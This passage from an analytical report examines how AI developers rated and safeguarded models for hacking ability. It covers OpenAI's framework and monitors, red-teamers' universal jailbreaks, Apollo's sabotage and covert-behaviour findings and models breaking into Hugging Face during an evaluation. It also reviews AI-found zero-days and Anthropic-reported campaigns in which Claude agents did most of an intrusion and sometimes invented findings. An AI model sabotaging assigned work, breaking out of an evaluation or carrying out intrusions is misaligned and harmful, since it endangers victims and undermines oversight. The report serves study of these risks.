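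OpenAI applied the precaution only once a model had passed every test. Until then, a single score below the mark, however close, could clear the model, as happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 87% on CVE-Bench. Anthropic's 2024 rule, by contrast, required a margin below the threshold. The commentary on OpenAI's framework had pointed out in 2025 that it had no such buffer, although OpenAI accepted that its tests showed only the minimum a model could do.

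### What the rating activated

OpenAI sorted hacking requests into three groups and trained the model to treat each differently. The model should help fully with low-risk dual-use requests, which have an ordinary or educational purpose. It should give a limited, safer answer to high-risk dual-use requests, which include complex exploitation and automated vulnerability research that professionals also do. It should refuse requests for harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or data from someone else's systems.

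Automated monitoring backed up the training. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decided which group each one belonged to. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 77.8% of the high-risk or harmful prompts and 88.8% of such responses. Of the responses it flagged, 24.1% belonged in those groups, so about three in four were false alarms. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous traffic even though this meant more false alarms, and it acknowledged that they could delay the discovery of real attackers.

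According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for developers, the system could send risky traffic to GPT-5.2, and the company expected the safeguards to affect a very small share of traffic. GPT-5.2 was clearly weaker on OpenAI's range, where GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 7 of the 11 older scenarios, but no weaker on Irregular's challenges. It is therefore uncertain how much the rerouting limited an attacker.

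OpenAI also kept a record of risk for each account and could warn, restrict or ban the user. Because these measures would also affect many defenders, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day. Logged-in users had the model's advanced abilities by default, but those who often made high-risk dual-use requests had to verify their identity to keep them. The programme covered work such as authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), vulnerability research and the analysis of malicious software. Members who repeatedly asked for harmful actions could lose their access.

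The rating also affected the launch. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming immediately, but OpenAI held back full access through its API, the interface that lets developers run a model automatically and at scale. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits for cyberdefence work.

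People hired to attack the safeguards found many gaps. One group spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a safeguard on every request in a test set. It found 6 complete and 14 partial ones. Another group spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the reasoning monitor failed to block and found 132 cases. Both groups tested the monitor with earlier models. With the monitor switched on, AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours.

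OpenAI decided that these findings did not need to delay the release. It argued that jailbreaks were hard to find, that account monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could fix known gaps quickly. Several imperfect layers of safeguards can work well together, and the testers mainly attacked one of them. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the commentary had criticized it in 2025 for not specifying how much assurance is sufficient. Six universal jailbreaks were therefore compatible with the High standard, and it is unclear how many would have violated it.

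### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

OpenAI did not implement the framework's safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own rules, which would also have breached SB 53, California's new AI safety law. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

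The disagreement is about a table in the framework. One column lists what OpenAI must do when a model is rated High in cybersecurity, including having High-standard safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment".

That column contains no further condition, and the critics read it as written. According to the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, a model that can get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means carrying out a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack without human direction.

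OpenAI said it meant the autonomy condition to apply to the safeguards as well. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. It concluded from substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is written from the Midas Project's side, Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

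The commentary on the April 2025 framework had noted the ambiguity before 2026. It said that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but that they might apply only together with long-range autonomy. Still, the critics' reading of the requirement is more natural, because a condition in a description of risk doesn't normally limit a rule in the next column.

OpenAI's position has a bigger weakness, even if its reading is correct. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. The same system card says that the model's performance on the cyber range suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but when it could not reliably measure autonomy, it accepted the lack of evidence as grounds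 for leaving out the safeguards.

The framework also allows a developer to satisfy the misalignment standard by showing that a model lacks the ability to act autonomously. The framework suggests using long-range autonomy tests as evidence, but OpenAI didn't have robust ones. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months and took the results as a sign that the model had little tendency towards misalignment. It reviewed that activity only afterwards, though, and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

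Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, provided some outside evidence about those risks. It found low but non-zero rates of covert behaviour. When it instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage AI research tasks, the model's average best-of-ten score was 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

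The dispute reopened in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project's founder said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. By September, OpenAI had accepted that the framework required safeguards for the internal use of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical, citing both the model's hacking ability and its autonomy.

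### Retiring the tests

GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model that OpenAI released with protections for High cyber ability. These protections built on the ones for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

The rating outlasted the tests behind it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the company had retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench because both were saturated. Signs of saturation had appeared in February, when two successive models got the same result on the CTFs and scored within three points of each other near the top of CVE-Bench. OpenAI had used these tests to show that a model was *not* High, which they could no longer do once every new model passed them. They also couldn't show how close a model was to Critical, which concerns zero-day exploits and novel attacks on hardened targets, so OpenAI turned to harder tests of exploit development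 and to expert-led trials on real software.

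## AI agents that found real vulnerabilities

The tests that OpenAI retired in 2026 used flaws that people had planted or already published. Since late 2024, AI systems had also been finding previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in real software. Before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra found zero-days later in 2026, the best-known cases involved Google's Big Sleep agent, OpenAI's o3 model, the entrants in a US government competition, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. None of these finds put a model past a cyber threshold, mainly because turning a flaw into an attack takes a lot of work.

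### From a flaw to an attack

That work has four steps:

1. **Finding** a mistake in the code and explaining how it weakens security. The explanation may be wrong.
2. **Reproducing** the flaw with an input that triggers it, usually by crashing the program. Anyone can check the result by running the same input.
3. **Exploiting** the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as reading private files or running code. Many crashes don't allow this, and modern defences block some that would.
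4. **Attacking** somebody's system with the exploit. The attacker has to reach a machine that runs the vulnerable version, get past its other defences and achieve something there.

Attackers can also use N-days, which are flaws that have already been publicly disclosed, instead of searching for new ones. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from N-days.

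### Big Sleep and SQLite

Google's security research team, Project Zero, built the AI agent Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. In early October 2024, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

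Google gave the agent SQLite's source code, a debugger and a recent change to the code, and asked it to look for related problems that the change might not have fixed. Google chose this task because it is easier for a language model than an open-ended search.

The agent did the rest by itself. Its first test failed because it relied on a module missing from that copy of SQLite, so the agent wrote another that didn't need it. That test crashed the program, though the bug was slightly different from the one the agent was looking for. The agent then explained the cause accurately but did not build an exploit. The crash came from a debugging check that ordinary copies of SQLite lack, and Google's researchers worked out that without the check the flaw would corrupt memory and probably be exploitable.

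SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release. Google then tried to find the flaw again by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing for 150 hours of processor time did not find it. The team still thought that a fuzzer designed for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. In July 2025, Google announced that the agent had found another SQLite flaw, this time in released versions. According to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), Google said it had found the flaw before attackers could exploit it.

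### o3 and the Linux kernel

In May 2025, a security researcher got a similar result using an ordinary model and no agent software. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes a test that began by checking whether o3 could find a flaw Heelan had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network.

Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code, a short description of ksmbd and the type of flaw to look for. The model had no tools and could not run code. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, compared with 3 of 100 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Heelan increased the code to about 12,000 lines, o3 found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But its other reports included a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, in which one connection frees memory that another is still using.

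This result reached only the first step. According to the report, an attacker could use the flaw to run code in the kernel, but o3 produced neither a crash nor an exploit. Heelan had to pick the valid report out of the output, and he estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. The flaw was real, and its entry in a Spanish government database, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899*, links to the kernel developers' fixes. Some of o3's reports also helped Heelan see that his proposed fix for the original flaw was inadequate.

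### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge final. Seven teams had entered systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credits for language models.

The systems received the source code of real open-source projects, into which the organisers had inserted flaws. The organisers also supplied fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to a particular part of the code (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). For some tasks, the systems also received a recent code change to examine. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. A working patch earned more points, but the task did not include writing an exploit.

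Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws. DARPA initially counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. The finalists found 83 more vulnerabilities in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

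The language models account for only part of these results. In a laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, which the researchers attribute mainly to the models' understanding of code. Reliability also mattered. The second- and third-place systems both stopped working partway through the competition, and the winner built much of its lead after that.

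DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, not per vulnerability. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by second-placed Trail of Bits, defines a task as any successful submission, including a patch or a correct assessment of a bug report. It puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws DARPA counted gives about $5,000 per flaw, which includes the cost of patches and of work that the seven teams duplicated.

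### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic reported a far larger number, more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that they had put the model in a simulated computer with the latest versions of the projects, along with debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no instructions on how to use those tools and no other software designed for finding flaws.

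Opus 4.6 chose its own methods. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, it tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and neither worked. It then read the project's history, found an earlier security fix and looked for places where the developers had not applied it. Google had set Big Sleep much the same task in 2024, but Opus 4.6 came up with the approach by itself. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it found a flaw that depended on an unusual property of the compression method, so a fuzzer could have run every line of that code without triggering it.

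Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws because a crash makes them easy to verify. The model removed duplicates and ranked the crashes, and then people checked every flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the confirmed flaws ranged from ones that could crash a system to ones that could corrupt memory. The figure of 500 therefore includes only flaws that Anthropic's staff or the outside researchers it brought in had validated. The software's maintainers had fixed only some of them by then, and Anthropic did not say what the search had cost.

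Some readers dismissed the announcement as advertising. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), disagreed. He thought vulnerability research might suit language models better than any other software task because it follows patterns and gives quick feedback.

Better evidence came a month later from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had no stake in the model. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

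Anthropic also tested whether the model could exploit the flaws it had submitted to Mozilla. It ran the test several hundred times, for about $4,000, and got working exploits in two cases. Both worked only because the testers had turned off some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking into one part of the browser. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

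### Why the finds did not count as crossings

| Result | Furthest step | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024 | Reproducing | A recent code change as a starting point |
| o3, 2025 | Finding | The code, the type of flaw and a review of the reports |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | Reproducing | Harnesses and, for some tasks, a code change |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Reproducing | Standard tools, then validation of each flaw |
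| Opus 4.6 on Firefox, March 2026 | Exploiting, in two cases | The flaws to exploit and a browser with weakened defences |

OpenAI's wording shows most clearly why such results fell short, although o3 was the only one of these models it applied to. Since April 2025, one way for a model to reach High has been to automate "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Only the last result in the table involved an exploit, so the others don't qualify. The phrase "operationally relevant" could also rule out some findings, such as the first SQLite flaw, which no attacker could have used in an operation because it never reached an official release.

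A model can also reach High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Firefox is among the best-tested programs in the world, but Opus 4.6 exploited a copy without its most important defence. For Critical, the 2025 text requires a model to develop zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, so breaking one such system would not qualify, however serious the flaw. Heelan's experiment would also fail the condition on human intervention, because he selected the code and sorted the reports. The systems in DARPA's final met that condition, but their task was not to build exploits.

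For most of 2025, Google's threshold was a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks. This threshold had the same effect, because a model that only found flaws would make just one part of an attack cheaper.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 used the zero-day findings as evidence that the model was more useful for discovering vulnerabilities at scale. It also reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had discovered new flaws in open- and closed-source software while testing the model. Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's existing cyber tests, so these findings were some of the best evidence left. In response, Anthropic added probes, which detect misuse from activity inside the model, and said it might block malicious traffic in real time.

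Google and OpenAI used such evidence less. Google revised its framework in February and September 2025, in the year after the first SQLite find, but did not give Big Sleep as a reason in either announcement. It based its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro mainly on purpose-built challenges. OpenAI rated its models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex on three kinds of test, none of which required a model to find a new flaw in real software.

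### Was it right to leave them out?

There is a good case that the ratings were sound. OpenAI and Google meant their thresholds to identify models that could cause severe harm, and a crash on a researcher's computer harms nobody. Opus 4.6 rarely turned a flaw into an exploit, even with defences switched off. Attackers already had plenty of N-days, and fuzzers that could find about half of the flaws planted for DARPA's final. The people who ran these searches also reported the flaws so that maintainers could fix them. Ben Asher and colleagues argued that defenders have the advantage while models are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A threshold based on discovery alone could have restricted these models when they were most useful for defence.

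Discovery alone can still help a skilled attacker, such as a government that already employs exploit developers. Anthropic's account of catastrophic risk includes poorly resourced states using AI to discover "highly novel vulnerabilities" and develop exploits. The real vulnerabilities a model finds are also better evidence of its ability than the tests that decided the ratings. Sixteen months after Big Sleep found one flaw, Anthropic reported more than 500. These totals aren't directly comparable, because Google's first experiment covered one project and Anthropic searched many. But no framework had a rule for responding to this kind of growth.

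The ratings were probably right, but the developers missed a chance for an early warning. Finding a vulnerability comes before exploiting it, so they could have based an alert threshold on the number of real vulnerabilities a model found. A developer could have run each new model on the same programs with the same budget, counted the flaws that maintainers confirmed, and started exploit tests once the count passed a set number.

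Anthropic came close to setting such a trigger in March 2026, when Ben Asher and colleagues wrote in a blog post that the company would need to consider additional safeguards if future models broke through the "exploitation barrier". They did not define the barrier or say how Anthropic would measure it, and the Responsible Scaling Policy contained no such commitment. Anthropic soon had to act on the statement, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026).

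## Intrusions run largely by AI agents

Attackers had used Claude to break into real organisations before Anthropic wrote about the "exploitation barrier" in March 2026. The company described two such campaigns in 2025, one by a criminal and one by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. In both, Claude did much of the hands-on work through the coding agent Claude Code.

### The extortion campaign

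Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to release it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal usually demanded $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more.

Claude took part in every phase. It looked for vulnerable systems on the internet, helped the criminal get into networks, and extracted and sorted the stolen data. It then studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal gave Claude standing instructions about preferred methods, but Anthropic reported that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take.

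It is unclear how closely the criminal supervised this work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop" in the same campaign, which made the company's next case look like a bigger advance.

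### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the next case in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

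The group had built software that ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each one part of the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel | Whether to go on to an attack |
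| Access | Found weaknesses, tested ways in and, once approved, used them | Whether to break in |
| Spreading through the network | Collected login details and worked out what they opened | Whether to use them, and on which sensitive systems |
| Theft of data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

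The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. A test of whether a model can write an advanced exploit would have missed much of what made this campaign work.

### Doubts about the autonomy figure

Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the group's requests. At its peak, the campaign generated several requests per second, too many for a person to type. Anthropic first announced thousands per second, but corrected this within days. The pace is good evidence that nobody directed each step, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage.

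The percentage depends on whether one counts time or decisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on getting into a network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People did between about 1% and 14% of the work by time in these examples, but they made nearly all the decisions to escalate the attack.

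Outside researchers had other objections. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, technical traces that other defenders can look for in their own networks. He also thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such cooperation from models that frustrated everyone else.

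Anthropic said in the report that it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Private sharing can protect victims, but it doesn't let outsiders check the attribution or the autonomy figure. Anthropic did publish indicators for a different espionage campaign in September 2026.

Anthropic addressed the point about ordinary tools more directly in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Guru, Moix and Klein acknowledged that GTG-1002 had used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated medium-risk. They argued that the group stood out because it had Claude link the techniques into a whole operation. Tentler's objection is weaker than it first appears, since the attackers had problems with the model too and most of their 30 targets have no confirmed intrusion. The exact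 percentage is Anthropic's estimate, which nobody outside the company can reproduce from the published evidence.

### What misuse reports can and cannot show

The two campaigns provide evidence that was unavailable from the tests. Most cyber ranges have no active defenders, whereas GTG-1002 got into working organisations that had good reason to defend themselves. Tests also rarely include a user who lies to the model. Both attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and its training to refuse harmful requests did not stop them.

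Misuse reports are much weaker evidence of uplift than uplift trials, because they have no comparison group. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly or with more staff. An uplift trial can measure that difference, at least for the people and tasks it includes.

The reports also cover only the attackers a developer catches. Anthropic cannot see what people do with another company's model, or with an open-weight model on their own computers. It also chooses which cases to publish, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse". The number of published cases is therefore a minimum, and a rise in that number could mean more attacks or better detection.

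The study by Guru and colleagues has the same problem on a larger scale. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each on the attacker's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may have favoured more active attackers.

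The espionage campaign was unusual. In their data, only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. Most accounts used it for preparation, such as writing malicious software.

### Models that had passed their release tests

Anthropic did not say which Claude model GTG-1002 had used. No Claude model's test results could have triggered a cyber threshold, because the company still had none.

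The model might not have met other companies' thresholds either. Until September 2025, Google's framework required a tenfold cut in the cost of a high-impact attack. If people did 10 to 20% of the work, the attackers cut their labour five- to tenfold. Even at 10%, the total cost would fall by less than tenfold, because the group also had to pay for the model, build its software and check Claude's results.

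OpenAI's High threshold includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Some of the victims probably fit that description, but people approved each major step, so the campaign met the threshold only if an operation with human approval counts as automated. High is meant to identify models that remove bottlenecks. A person who spends ten minutes approving hours of work is hardly a bottleneck, so by that standard the campaign came close to the threshold.

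### What Anthropic changed

The intrusions most clearly affected detection. After the extortion campaign, Anthropic began building a classifier for such activity and shared indicators privately with partners. After the espionage campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and started work on early detection of autonomous attacks. By June 2026 it was blocking some prohibited requests to its most capable models in real time, such as attempts to steal data in bulk. It also sent higher-risk dual-use work through a verification programme for defenders.

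Anthropic's threat model changed too. Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The number of techniques an attacker used predicted it about as poorly. Anthropic therefore began developing ways to detect an agent that carries out many steps by itself, since each step may look ordinary.

The effect on thresholds is harder to trace. Anthropic wrote that the espionage case had informed its "cyber harm policy frameworks", but did not mention a capability threshold, and it had none for hacking when it released Claude Opus 4.6 three months later. In December 2025, less than a month after Anthropic's report, OpenAI described a High model as one that could meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. That wording fits the campaign better than OpenAI's earlier text, but the timing alone does not show that the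 campaign led to the new wording.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the method from the November case had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one criminal case, attackers used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian-speaking espionage group used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

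Anthropic concluded that AI's main danger was helping attackers work faster and more widely, not producing exploits in bulk, but one of its own cases complicates that view. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a group that included Chinese undergraduates and used Claude to search for vulnerabilities around the clock. One of the group's projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

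Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and cited their safeguards as a reason. This is encouraging, but the company would also have found none if a few attackers had escaped detection.

### Faster and cheaper attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available agent software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agents searched more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but they were noisy, so they were easy to detect. The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the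 attacks it had seen.

On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a similar warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The warning calls ordinary AI "super intelligence", which *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) attributes to a presidential order. The FBI reported campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It described "largely automated cyberattacks" that quickly combined many small configuration mistakes to gain control of a system.

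Both agencies singled out ARTEX, an open-source AI agent tool for security testing that attackers began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels had been found by late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so the count shows how widely people used the tool, not how many attacks took place.

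These attacks would not count towards a threshold based on novelty, such as OpenAI's Critical level, which requires zero-day exploits or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The NCSC saw neither, so even thousands of such break-ins would not be evidence that a model was near Critical.

These intrusions matter much more for thresholds based on scale. Suppose a criminal attacks 100 organisations by hand and gets into 10. If agents let the same criminal attack 1,000 with half the success rate, the criminal gets into 50 without any new technique. OpenAI's High threshold covers this kind of change. Google's autonomy threshold matched it even more closely, but the company dropped that threshold in September 2025, a year before the NCSC saw the rise.

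Scale is hard to use as a threshold, however, because someone has to measure it. Google's current threshold depends on additional harm "at severe scale", but the FBI gave no figures for incidents, victims or losses. A developer also controls only its own models. Stronger safeguards and account checks can reduce illegal reselling of access, but they cannot take back an open model that attackers have already downloaded.

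The lack of novelty may not last. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models completed AISI's hardest range, which contained no planted flaw, and on 1 December, a week after its first finding, the NCSC described this as "a significant step up in cyber capability". The autumn attackers relied largely on cheaper models, but the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

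## Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to a group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold, so the policy did not require this decision.

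### How hacking dropped out of the scaling policy

From May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic worked under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Like the October 2024 revision, it listed "Cyber Operations" without setting a threshold. It defined the term as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

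For this ability, Anthropic promised only to keep assessing the risk by consulting experts, testing models before or after release, and recording notable results. It would also consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced hacking skills. Because testing could come after release, Anthropic did not have to use the results to decide whether to release a model, and it had to do very little if a model scored high. As in 2024, Anthropic said these skills were valuable for defence. It also thought the right threshold and safeguards were still unclear.

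Version 3.0 removed even this entry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, has four thresholds:

- significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- significant help with new kinds of such weapons
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself

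Anthropic gave general reasons for rewriting the policy, mainly that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry, and dropped its implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. It also found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid".

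None of these reasons is about hacking. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had removed the references to cyber operations without explanation. They suggested that the company might now think cyber risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The new definition of catastrophic risk gives this some support. In 2023, Anthropic counted hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe, and a very large cyberattack might cause that much. Version 3.0 refers to "the most severe potential harms", such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and few cyberattacks would be that severe.

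Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February. Version 3.0 took effect the same day, and with it Anthropic stopped listing hacking as an ability to watch, even though the new model fitted the old description. There is no evidence that one event led to the other.

### The benchmark results

Anthropic reported three main hacking tests in the system card for Mythos Preview. The card shows some of the numbers below only in charts, and those numbers come from *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cyber chapter.

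| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 capture-the-flag challenges | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description, with one attempt at each | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox 147 | Exploit flaws in the JavaScript engine, counting partial success | 84.0% | 15.2% |
| Firefox 147 without the two most useful flaws | As above | 85.2% | 7.6% |

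Cybench is a public collection of 40 challenges, but Anthropic could run only 35 of them. Mythos Preview solved all 35 in each of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%, so the test could no longer measure improvement. Anthropic said it was considering whether to keep reporting such tests.

CyberGym, which uses flaws from open-source projects, still showed a difference between the two models. Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6. With 1,507 tasks, chance cannot explain the 16-percentage-point gap. But like other tests of known flaws, CyberGym does not measure how well a model finds new ones.

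The Firefox test came from Anthropic's work with Mozilla, in which Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned that experiment into a standard test after Mozilla fixed the flaws. The model started from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and had five attempts at each group, or 250 in total. It had to read a secret and copy it to another location, which requires running code that the browser's JavaScript engine does not normally allow. Anthropic gave half marks for partial control of a crash and full marks for running code freely.

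The 84% therefore includes partial successes. Mythos Preview achieved full control in 72.4% of attempts (181 of 250). That is still far more than Opus 4.6 managed, but almost all the successful runs used the same two flaws. The model usually surveyed the whole set of crashes and chose one of the two, whichever crash it started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate of full control fell to 4.4%, although the model still got at least partial control in most attempts. Across both versions of the test, it reached full control through four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

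The headline figure is thus a better guide to how reliably the model gets in when at least one good flaw is available, and an attacker needs only one. It is a poor guide to how many flaws the model can exploit. The main limitation is that the test copy lacked the browser's sandbox and several other defences, so a success would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

### Real software and simulated networks

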